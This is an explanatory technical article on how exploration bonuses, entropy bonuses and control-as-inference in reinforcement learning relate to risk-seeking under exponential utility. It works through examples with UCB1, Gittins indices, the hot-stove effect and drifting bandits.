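# Optimistic exploration and maximum-entropy objectives as sources of risk-seeking behaviour

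## Risk attitudes, exponential utility and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that always repeats the best thing it has found so far may never find anything better, so designers give it an incentive to explore. An exploration bonus raises the estimated value of options the agent has little information about. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for choosing its actions partly at random. Both can look like what economists call risk-seeking, which means valuing an uncertain payoff above its average. Some exploration methods are mathematically identical to risk-seeking, others resemble it only superficially, and a few make the agent more cautious. Telling them apart requires some ideas from control theory, economics and statistics.

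### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. Because chance enters at every step, one policy can produce many different returns. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards.

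An equation that goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s ties the value of a state, under the best policy, to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The maximum is over actions and the sum averages the value of the next states, because the agent chooses its action but not the state that follows.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) explains how the equation yields a policy. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can start from any guess at V, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat; under mild conditions the guesses converge. If it doesn't know them, it can use Q-learning. It tries an action in some state, observes the next state, and moves its estimate for that action partway towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action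 in the next state. Q-learning corrects estimates only for actions the agent tries, so it needs exploration.

### Risk attitudes and the certainty equivalent

The Bellman equation is risk-neutral. It gives a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails the same value as a certain 5. People usually are not risk-neutral. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing with one that pays 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, but most people choose the certain 50.

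Economists describe such preferences with a utility function u, which assigns a number u(x) to each payoff x, and assume that the decision-maker maximises the average of u(X), where X is the uncertain payoff. The shape of u then determines the attitude to risk. A concave u flattens as x grows, so the step from 5 to 10 adds less utility than the step from 0 to 5, and a risk-averse decision-maker of this kind prefers a sure 5 to the coin flip. A convex u steepens as x grows and makes the decision-maker risk-seeking, while a linear u makes the decision-maker risk-neutral.

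Utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to convert them back into payoffs. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed payoff that the decision-maker finds exactly as good, or u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where E is the average. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the smallest sum for which an agent would give up its turn. The coin flip has a certainty equivalent of 2.5 with u(x) = √x and about 7.07 with u(x) = x². A risk-averse decision-maker's certainty equivalent is below the mean, and the difference is the risk premium, which Pratt (1964) studies in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. The usual measure of risk aversion at a given payoff, −u″(x)/u′(x), is named after Arrow and Pratt.

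### Exponential utility

Under square-root utility, adding 100 to both outcomes, so that the coin pays 100 or 110, raises the certainty equivalent to 104.94 and reduces the risk premium from 2.5 to 0.06. That may be reasonable for a person who has grown richer, but it is a problem for an agent in the middle of a long run, because its attitude to the next gamble then depends on how much reward it has already collected. Exponential utility avoids this. Maddison and colleagues note that the exponential form follows from requiring that adding a fixed amount to every outcome add exactly that amount to the certainty equivalent.

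Up to scale, the utility function is exp(x/τ) when τ is positive and −exp(x/τ) when τ is negative. Its certainty equivalent is

τ log E[exp(X/τ)]

The number τ is the temperature of the exponential weighting. The agent is risk-seeking when τ is positive and risk-averse when it is negative, and the Arrow–Pratt measure is −1/τ at every payoff. Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced the criterion to sequential decision problems in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, and according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, "risk-sensitive" has often referred specifically to this criterion since then.

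For the coin flip at τ = 5, the two outcomes give exp(10/5) ≈ 7.39 and exp(0) = 1. Their average is 4.19, the logarithm of that is 1.43, and multiplying by 5 gives 7.17, so this agent would turn down a sure 7 for a gamble worth 5 on average. At τ = −5 the same steps give 2.83, so the agent would accept a sure 3 to avoid the flip.

| τ | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip | Mean + variance/2τ |
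|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 7.17 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 9.31 | 17.50 |
| −1 | 0.69 | −7.50 |
| −5 | 2.83 | 2.50 |
| −50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

When τ is large in magnitude, whether positive or negative, the exponential is nearly linear over the range of payoffs, so the certainty equivalent approaches the mean. As τ approaches 0 from above, the certainty equivalent rises to the best outcome with nonzero probability, and as τ approaches 0 from below, it falls to the worst. A small positive τ therefore means a strong appetite for risk, not a weak one. The temperature τ also has the same units as the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten without changing τ changes the agent's attitude to risk.

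The last column of the table comes from the Gaussian case. If X has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(X/τ) is exp(μ/τ + σ²/2τ²), and the certainty equivalent is exactly μ + σ²/2τ. For other distributions this formula is an approximation, which is good when τ is large. At τ = 1 it gives the coin flip a certainty equivalent of 17.5, which is more than the largest possible payoff. It also ignores skewness, so it misses that a rare large prize attracts a risk-seeking agent far more than it puts off a risk-averse one. The lottery with the prize of 1,000 has a certainty equivalent of about 139 at τ = 500, which is 89 above its mean, and about 22 at τ = −500, which is only 28 below. The approximation would put both 47.5 from the mean.

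Notation for this quantity varies, and β often stands for 1/τ or for −1/τ. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that there is no consensus even on the sign.

Over many steps there is a further choice to make. One can take the certainty equivalent of the whole return, but Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that this generally yields no Bellman equation and can produce plans the agent would later want to abandon. The alternative is to apply the formula at every step, in place of the average over next states:

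V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ τ log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/τ) ]

This exponential backup over outcomes changes the average over next states, which the agent does not choose. The soft Bellman backup, a close relative, changes the maximum over actions instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, Mortensen and Talebi prove that learning under the exponential backup requires, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows exponentially in 1/(|τ|(1 − γ)), a term absent from risk-neutral learning. This holds for both risk-seeking and risk-averse agents, and Bahrami and colleagues show that a known algorithm attains that exponent.

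### Risk as altered belief

Exponential utility has a second description, in which the agent has no taste for risk and holds distorted beliefs instead. It needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when q and p agree, and infinite if q gives some chance to an outcome that p rules out. For positive τ,

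τ log Eₚ[exp(X/τ)] = max over q of { E_q[X] − τ KL(q‖p) }

The subscript on E shows which probabilities the average uses. On the right, the agent chooses beliefs to maximise its expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from p. The best choice multiplies each p(x) by exp(x/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. For the coin flip at τ = 5, this raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.88 and the expected payoff to 8.81. The divergence is 0.328, and subtracting the penalty of five times that, or 1.64, leaves 7.17. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning energy storage, uses the identity in this form and calls it by its usual name, the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

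With a negative τ the maximum becomes a minimum:

τ log Eₚ[exp(X/τ)] = min over q of { E_q[X] + |τ| KL(q‖p) }

Now an imaginary opponent chooses the beliefs, and the penalty keeps them from becoming too extreme. The probability of heads drops to 0.12 and the expected payoff to 1.19. Adding the penalty of 1.64 gives 2.83. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) has a short proof. For any q, the expression in braces exceeds the exponential value by |τ| times the divergence of q from the tilted probabilities, which is never negative.

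The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the risk-averse version to study robust decisions, in which a planner distrusts her own model and guards against others close to it. She makes the same choices as a planner who trusts the model completely and is averse to risk. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) derives this equivalence for sequential problems.

Caplin and Leahy (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, use the same device in the opposite direction. Their decision-makers enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and shade their beliefs accordingly, at a KL cost. Caplin and Leahy cite a race-track finding that bettors rated their horse's chances higher just after placing the bet than other bettors did just before. Because of the penalty, wishful thinkers still treat unlikely events as unlikely and impossible ones as impossible. Burgh and Melo (2023), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky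 Thinking*, show that the wishful thinker's valuation is the risk-seeking formula above, and that choices alone cannot separate a wishful thinker from an expected-utility maximiser with a suitably transformed utility. This matters for exploration because many exploration methods rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty, the rule of acting as if each poorly known option were as good as the evidence still allows. The rule concerns belief, but an observer who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to tell it from a taste for risk.

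Burgh and Melo also write that a wishful thinker picks the riskiest alternative. This is true only under their own measure of risk, which rises with the mean as well as the spread; at τ = 5, a wishful thinker still prefers a sure 8 to the coin flip. An agent can also be optimistic without having exponential utility. With a strong enough chi-squared penalty, Burgh and Melo get the mean plus a multiple of the variance instead. Hashidate proves that within a broad family of divergences that includes both KL and chi-squared, only KL gives the exponential form.

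### Ignorance and chance

The probabilities p can mix two kinds of uncertainty, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates with a coin that may be fair or biased. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. You don't know the coin's bias, but a thousand flips would tell you almost exactly how biased it is. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world itself. Even if you knew the bias, you could not say how the next flip would land, and further flips would not help. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) adds that the line between the two depends on the model in use: if you knew the full physical state of the coin in the air, much of what had seemed like chance would turn out to be lack of knowledge.

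Plain exponential utility treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Suppose one coin is fair and another is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, at even odds. Each pays 10 on heads. For a single flip at τ = 5, both have a certainty equivalent of 7.17. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds by first averaging over chance within each world the agent considers possible, then applying τ log E[exp(·/τ)] to the expected returns across those worlds. This lowers the fair coin's value to 5 but leaves the trick coin's at 7.17. One flip of the trick coin reveals which kind it is, so its value becomes 10 or 0 and the premium over its expected return disappears. An agent that is risk-seeking about chance would still value a flip of the fair coin at 7.17 after a million flips.

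Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested their version in a small grid world, with about 100 runs for each setting. Their more risk-seeking agents had higher regret, which is the reward lost during learning relative to an agent that knows the best risk-neutral policy from the start. They interpreted this as over-exploration. Favouring actions whose outcomes are poorly known can therefore reduce an agent's reward, even if that preference later fades.

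An agent can also hold different attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty. Hashidate analyses this for cautious decision-makers, with one parameter for uncertainty within a model and another for uncertainty about which model is right. If the two parameters are equal, only the models' average prediction matters, which is why the two coins above came out equal. If they differ, the caution an observer would infer varies between gambles, depending on how much of the variance comes from disagreement between the models. An observer can't learn the decision-maker's attitude to such disagreement from a gamble on which all the models agree, so tests with known odds may be little help in predicting how an agent treats unknown odds.

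More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a learner that sees endless fair coin flips in one place but must answer a question that depends on a hidden bit visible only in another. Its uncertainty stays the same however many flips it sees, but a single look in the other place removes all of it. The paper also studies ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement is often used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Under some kinds of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains. Under others, it reflects little except the networks' random starting points. A bonus based on that disagreement could therefore fade too early or keep rewarding noise.

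### Entropy and the agent's own randomness

Young measures the learner's uncertainty as log 2, the entropy of a fair coin flip. Entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the standard measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is. It is 0 for a certain outcome, about 0.33 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, about 0.69 (log 2) for a fair coin, and log n for n equally likely outcomes. Entropy depends on the probabilities and not on the payoffs, so a flip between 0 and 10 has the same entropy as a flip between 4.99 and 5.01, though the spread in the second would barely affect a risk-seeking agent.

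An entropy bonus adds to the reward τ times the entropy of the agent's own choice of action. τ is again called the temperature, but here it sets how much the agent is rewarded for acting randomly, rather than the strength of an exponential weighting over what the world does. The shared name has some basis. With n actions, the entropy of a policy equals log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the bonus amounts to a KL penalty on action probabilities, and the dual formula applies to it. *InFlow* applies the formula to both the controls and the transitions within one method. The algebra is the same in both cases, but an agent can stop randomising its actions whenever that improves its results, and it has no such control over the randomness in the transitions.

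A toy problem from Maddison and colleagues shows why it matters whether randomness comes from the agent's own actions. An agent acts for two steps and at each step stays where it is with probability p, so its average return is 1.5p² − 2p + 1. If p starts above 2/3, ordinary learning raises it to 1, where the average return is 0.5, and misses p = 0, where the average return is 1. With enough risk-seeking during training, every starting point leads to p = 0. They suggest that risk-seeking training may help in deterministic environments, where a seemingly lucky high return came from actions the agent can repeat. In a random environment, the agent can repeat every action and still not get the same return. Maddison and colleagues add that risk-seeking does not in general guarantee a better average return.

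A bonus for the unknown, a bonus for randomness and a preference for lucky outcomes can all lead an agent to the same bold choice early in learning, but to very different behaviour later. These and other exploration methods can be distinguished by which uncertainty they reward, whether the agent controls that uncertainty, and whether the reward fades as the agent learns.

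## A bandit algorithm that adds a bonus for untried options

The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, is the simplest problem that requires exploration. At each step the agent pulls one arm and receives a random reward. Its pulls do not change the payout rates, so they affect later rewards only through what the agent learns.

Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret. If the best arm has an average reward of μ*, the regret after n pulls is nμ* minus the algorithm's expected total reward. Each pull of an arm whose average reward is 0.1 below the best adds 0.1 to the regret. If an agent makes a fixed share of its pulls at random, its regret grows in proportion to n, because it keeps exploring after it no longer needs to. In a 1985 paper, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n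 for any strategy that does well across all such problems, and they found strategies that achieve this rate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits their paper with the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the principle in a general form: the agent considers every environment that is still plausible given its data, picks the most favourable, and takes the action that would be best there.

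### UCB1 with two arms

Lai and Robbins's strategies were hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a much simpler one called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". It assumes rewards between 0 and 1. It pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index:

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm and t is the number of pulls of all arms together. The square root is the exploration bonus. Suppose that after 100 pulls two arms stand as follows:

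| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

UCB1 pulls B, although B has the lower average reward so far. B's index of 1.46 is not a forecast of its reward, since no reward can exceed 1. If B's average stays at 0.5, UCB1 pulls it 44 times in a row before returning to A. If the true means are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, those pulls add 4.4 to the regret.

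### Why optimism limits regret

The bonus is large enough that an arm's true mean almost never exceeds its index. For an arm with a given number of pulls, the probability that it does is at most t⁻⁴, or one in a hundred million at t = 100. The same bound applies to the probability that the arm's observed average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus.

Suppose that neither of these rare errors has occurred and UCB1 pulls an inferior arm. That arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's index, which is at least μ*. The inferior arm's index is also at most its own true mean plus twice its bonus, so the gap between the two arms' true means, Δ, is at most twice that bonus. Each pull shrinks the bonus, and once the arm has had more than 8 ln t/Δ² pulls, UCB1 can no longer make this mistake. An optimistic choice is therefore either nearly right, and so loses little reward, or informative,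 and so makes the same mistake less likely. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an arm has a high index because it has given high rewards or because the agent has hardly tried it, and that both are good reasons to pull it.

From this argument, Auer and colleagues prove that in n pulls UCB1 chooses an inferior arm on average at most 8 ln n/Δ² times, plus a constant of about 4.3. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million pulls, that is about 11,000 pulls, or 1.1% of the total. The guarantee is loose. If the arms pay either 0 or 1, Lai and Robbins's lower bound is about 680 pulls. If the observed averages matched the true means, UCB1 would pull the inferior arm about 2,500 times in the first million pulls and about 200 times in the second million.

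The bonus goes to zero on the better arm, but on the worse arm it settles near 0.1, the size of the gap, because the logarithm of t keeps rising while the agent isn't pulling that arm. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) points out that an arm's bonus grows without limit while its count stays fixed, so UCB1 keeps retrying every arm forever, though more and more rarely.

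Logarithmic regret can also be achieved without optimism. Auer and colleagues prove a similar result for ε-greedy, which pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best average, provided that ε falls in proportion to 1/n. In their experiments, a well-tuned ε-greedy almost always performed best, but tuning it requires knowing roughly how large the gap is, and performance drops quickly when the tuning is wrong.

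### A preference for ignorance but not for noise

If A and B had the same average, UCB1 would choose B, because B has been pulled fewer times. UCB1 assigns an arm a higher value when its estimate of that arm's average is more uncertain. In this sense it is risk-seeking about epistemic uncertainty, like Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's agent, which paid a premium for a trick coin but not for a fair one.

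Now suppose that the two arms have had equally many pulls, and that one always pays 0.5 while the other pays 0 or 1 with equal odds. UCB1 gives them the same bonus, because its formula contains only counts. An agent with exponential utility at τ = 0.5 would value the noisy arm at 0.72 and the steady one at 0.5, however often it had pulled them. (Auer and colleagues also tried a variant whose bonus grows with an arm's estimated variance, and that variant would favour the noisy arm.)

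Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, call an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it is equally likely to choose any two arms with the same mean, and risk-averse if it favours the one with less spread. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that UCB algorithms divide their pulls evenly between equally good arms, so they count as risk-neutral on this definition. Thompson sampling, by contrast, can divide its pulls very unevenly even between two identical arms. It draws a plausible value for each arm at random from the agent's beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

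The definition covers only long-run behaviour, however. During the first hundred pulls, UCB1 still pays to try what it doesn't know.

### Risk-neutral agents also pay for information

The strongest objection to calling UCB1 risk-seeking is that an agent can give up reward to try an unknown option without having any preference about risk. In a second version of the trick coin example, the coin is still equally likely to have two heads or two tails, but the agent may flip it every round for as long as it likes, or stop and collect a fixed salary every round from then on. The agent is risk-neutral and discounts rewards by a factor of γ for each round of delay.

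One flip shows whether the trick coin always lands heads or always lands tails. After heads the agent keeps flipping and earns 10 a round, and after tails it takes the salary. It is indifferent between trying the coin and taking the salary from the start when the salary is 5/(1 − γ/2), or 9.09 at γ = 0.9. For a fair coin the indifference point is 5 at any γ, because the flips give the agent no information it can use. At γ = 0.605 the trick coin is worth a salary of 7.17, the same value that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's formula gives for a single flip at τ = 5. A patient risk-neutral agent can therefore make the same choices as an agent with a taste for epistemic risk.

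The break-even salary is the Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe it as a way to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. This is close to a certainty equivalent, but the premium here comes from the agent's freedom to leave, since it can stay with an arm that turns out well and loses only a little time on one that turns out badly. Utility is linear in reward, but the value of having access to the arm is a convex function of the agent's estimate of the arm's mean. If the arms are independent and change only when the agent pulls them, always choosing the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward.

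In Scully and Terenin's main example, an agent that maximises its average payoff may look like a gambler. The agent has an open box containing 10 and may open two more, at a cost of 1 each, before taking one prize. One closed box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and the other holds 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. On their own, the boxes are worth 6 and 2.6 after the cost of opening them. The best plan is to open the box that might hold 18 first, because it has the higher index (13 against 12), and to open the other only if the first is empty. This yields 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for the opposite order and 10 for stopping at once.

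The two explanations make different predictions when the agent has little or no future reward to consider. With γ at zero, the trick coin is worth only 5 to a risk-neutral agent, while an agent with a taste for epistemic risk still values it at 7.17. UCB1 acts like a risk-seeker on the last pull of a run. Its formula ignores how many pulls remain, so it would still choose B over A, losing 0.1 on average for information it can never use. But the bonus is there to serve expected reward over the whole run, which is what UCB1's guarantee concerns, so "risk-seeking" describes some of the algorithm's individual choices much better than its purpose.

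### The hot-stove effect

Without a bonus, learning tends to produce the opposite bias. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. A learner keeps choosing an option it has overestimated and soon discovers the error, but it avoids options that have gone badly, so it never finds out when it has underestimated one. Denrell and March conclude that people and organisations can look averse to risk and novelty simply because they repeat what has worked.

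Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives a worked example. A learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise it draws one more. After the extra draws, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. The mean final estimate across many learners is therefore −0.141, even though each learner simply averages its own draws. It is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5. Because the bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, a noisy option looks worse on average than a steady one with the same mean. Bayesian learners are right on average, but more than half of them still end up with an estimate below their prior mean.

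Haupt and Narayanan prove that this bias can lead ε-greedy to choose a safe lever with probability approaching one, even though the algorithm wasn't designed to be cautious. In their example, one lever always pays 0, the other pays +1 or −1 with equal odds, and ε falls to zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring altogether. The effect lasted a long time in their simulations even when the risky lever paid more on average, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2. They are concerned that lenders may keep refusing groups whose credit histories vary more, because lenders get no repayment data from applicants they refuse.

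Adding a large enough bonus of UCB1's form to ε-greedy's averages makes the algorithm risk-neutral under Haupt and Narayanan's definition. The bonus sends the agent back to arms that had bad luck early on, so that new data can correct the estimates. In a simulation with a bonus about seventy times smaller than UCB1's, the algorithm remained risk-averse. When Haupt and Narayanan instead reweighted past rewards to remove the bias from the estimates entirely, it became risk-seeking. Denrell and March add that protection against the hot-stove effect has a drawback, because a learner that is slower to give up on options also spends longer on bad ones. Still, part of an optimistic agent's apparent taste for risk only offsets the caution that the learning process would otherwise create.

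### Bonuses in a changing world

All of this assumes that the arms' means stay fixed. If they drift, old observations become less informative and an agent has good reason never to stop exploring. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) asks what the best bonus should reward in that case. In his model, each arm's mean changes at every time step by a random amount with variance v, which he calls volatility. A pull shows the current mean plus noise with variance s, which he calls stochasticity. The agent tracks each arm with a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a drifting quantity from noisy readings. The filter gives a best estimate m of the arm's mean and a variance P that measures the remaining uncertainty. P grows by v at each step in which the agent doesn't pull the arm.

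Piray defines the value of an arm by the break-even salary, as in the coin example, and shows that it equals m plus a bonus that depends only on the uncertainty. He then proves that, for a given P, the bonus never falls when the drift v rises and never rises when the noise s does. Noise can't raise the bonus because an agent with clean readings could add random noise to them and then copy whatever an agent with noisy readings would do, so clean readings can't be worth less. Drift raises the bonus because each new observation then has more to reveal, and an agent that is free to leave gains more from good news than it loses from bad. In a world with drift, a risk-neutral agent should therefore have a bonus that never fades, so such a bonus is not evidence of a taste for risk.

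The words "for a given P" matter because noise also slows learning, which keeps P high. Noise can therefore raise an exploration bonus even when the bonus depends only on the agent's uncertainty. For arms with v = 4 that the agent pulls at every step, Piray's formulas give a long-run P of about 4.3 when s = 9 and about 58 when s = 900. The version of UCB he tests adds two standard deviations of the agent's uncertainty about an arm's next mean, which is 5.8 for the first arm and 15.7 for the second. Both bonuses exceed the standard deviation of the arms' starting means, which is 5.

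Piray compared several policies on four drifting arms, averaging 1,000 runs of 200 steps each. His own policy, CAUSE, estimates what an arm's mean would be if all future rewards turned out well. It models the probability of success with an S-shaped curve that levels off at one. The exponential index is derived the same way, but with an exponential function instead of the S-shaped curve. The table gives each policy's discounted regret.

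| Policy | Arms differ in noise | Arms differ in drift | Arms differ in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 84.5 | 323.3 | 59.5 |
| UCB | 100.1 | 139.5 | 47.4 |
| Exponential index | 196.9 | 551.4 | 163.8 |
| Gittins index for each arm | 74.1 | 125.0 | 42.6 |
| CAUSE | 74.0 | 103.3 | 39.2 |

UCB did much better than no exploration where the arms differed in drift, but worse than no exploration where they differed in noise. Halving its bonus brought it level with CAUSE in the last two columns, but no setting that Piray tried did so in the first. The Gittins index did worse under strong drift because its guarantee holds only if arms stay unchanged while the agent is not pulling them. When all the arms drift, the optimal policy is generally infeasible to compute. In six two-arm problems where Piray could compute the optimal policy, CAUSE was statistically tied with it.

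The exponential index did worse than no exploration in every column. Like risk-seeking exponential utility, it multiplies the agent's beliefs about an arm by an exponential, here with temperature τ = 1 − γ. This gives a bonus of (P + v)/(1 − γ). Piray attributes the poor results to two features of this formula. Noise affects the bonus only through P, so the bonus does not distinguish an arm worth observing from one that is only noisy, and drift does not shorten the period over which the agent expects information to be useful. The size of the bonus may matter as much. At γ = 0.95 it is twenty times the variance, or more than 500 at the start of a run, which is far larger than any real difference between the arms. Piray varied the size of the bonus for UCB and CAUSE but reports only one setting for the exponential index, so his results do not rule out exponential weighting with a better-chosen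 temperature, which the K-learning algorithm uses.

In these comparisons every agent was given v and s. In a further experiment, Piray made the agents infer both from the rewards, which is difficult because drift and noise both scatter the observations. One agent could not revise its estimate of the noise, so it attributed most of the scatter to drift. It therefore treated random variation as something it could still learn about, and explored the noisiest arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that could learn both quantities.

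## Planning by assuming success in a world with chance

UCB1 is optimistic only about what the agent has yet to learn. An agent that knows every probability in its world has no use for that kind of optimism, but it can still be optimistic about chance outcomes. This happens in control as inference, a family of methods that treat planning as a problem in statistics. The planner assumes that a run has gone well and infers which actions the agent probably took, so existing algorithms for statistical inference can be used for planning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the framework and explains its main flaw, which is that in a world with chance the planner assumes good luck as well as good actions.

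### From rewards to probabilities

Levine attaches to each step t of a run a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, the optimality variable, whose probability depends on the reward:

P(Oₜ = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how steeply the probability that Oₜ = 1 falls as the reward falls. Rewards must not be positive, because a probability can't exceed 1, but for runs of a fixed length, subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the resulting policy. The planner then assumes that Oₜ = 1 at every step and applies Bayes' rule, which makes the conditional probability of a run proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by exp(total reward/τ). If the world contains no chance, the run with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable.

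To get a policy from this, the planner works backwards from the last step. Let β(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the same probability before the agent has picked an action. At the last step β(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)/τ). At earlier steps,

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

β(s) = (1/n) Σ β(s, a)

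These quantities are the backward messages. The factor 1/n comes from the starting assumption that the agent picks uniformly among its n actions. The policy is the probability of action a given success, which is β(s, a)/(n β(s)) by Bayes' rule.

The connection with reinforcement learning appears when one takes logarithms. Write Q(s, a) for τ log β(s, a) and V(s) for τ log β(s). The two equations become

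Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/τ)

V(s) = τ log [(1/n) Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)]

Q corresponds to the action values that Q-learning estimates, and V to the state values in the Bellman equation. Both lines take the logarithm of an average of exponentials. In the first line, this replaces the ordinary average over next states, and in the second it replaces the maximum over actions. In a deterministic world, there is only one next state, so the first line reduces to Q = r + V(s′), as in ordinary planning. The soft Bellman backup uses this operation only over actions, while exact inference also uses it over next states.

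### Why the operation is harmless for actions

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 3, 2 and 0, and that τ = 1. The formula for V gives 2.25. For an agent with risk-seeking exponential utility, this is the certainty equivalent of picking an action uniformly at random. It exceeds the average Q-value of 1.67, so formally the agent values the gamble at more than its average. Levine omits the factor 1/n, and this raises the value by log 3 (1.10) to 3.35.

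The dual formula for exponential utility shows why this premium is harmless. It tilts the uniform action probabilities to 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. These tilted probabilities are the agent's own policy, whereas for a gambler they would be wishful beliefs. When the agent follows this policy, its expected Q-value really is 2.64. The other 0.71 of Levine's 3.35 is the policy's entropy, which is the entropy bonus at τ = 1.

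Ito and Kashima (2024) prove a stronger result in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*. In a deterministic world, the best policy under an entropy bonus is the same whether the agent is risk-neutral, risk-averse or, within limits, risk-seeking, even though its random choices make its rewards uncertain. In the example, adding a bonus of −log π(a) to each action's reward, where π(a) is the action's probability under the policy, gives totals of 3 + 0.35, 2 + 1.35 and 0 + 3.35. The total is the same for every action, so the agent's attitude to risk doesn't change which policy is best.

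The agent receives the constant log n at every step, so the total grows with the length of the run. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can stop, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, or wait, which earns nothing and returns it to the same choice with some probability. If that probability is 0.9, Tolpin's soft Bellman equation at τ = 1 makes the agent wait 78% of the time, because a longer run lets it collect the bonus more often. Subtracting log 2 at each step reduces this to 46%. The bonus makes the agent favour longer runs, which is different from favouring risk but also reduces the reward it earns.

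### The same operation applied to luck

Now let the agent choose between a sure 3 and a lottery that leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The lottery is worth 1 on average. At τ = 1, exact inference values it at

log(0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(0)) = 7.70

If the losing state is worth −100 instead of 0, the average falls to −89, but the value changes only in the fourth decimal place and still rounds to 7.70. This fits the problem Levine describes, in which one very good outcome dominates the backup even when other outcomes are likely and extremely bad.

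| τ | Value of the lottery | Value if losing costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| 1 | 7.70 | 7.70 |
| 2 | 5.51 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.59 | −13.02 |
| 100 | 1.05 | −81.73 |

The lottery's value exceeds the sure 3 only when τ is below about 4, or below about 3 in the version with the loss of 100. Lower temperatures therefore make this agent more risk-seeking. This is easy to get wrong because under an entropy bonus, a lower temperature makes an agent less random and brings it closer to ordinary planning. With exact inference, a designer who lowered τ to make this agent more reliable would get one that plans for the best case.

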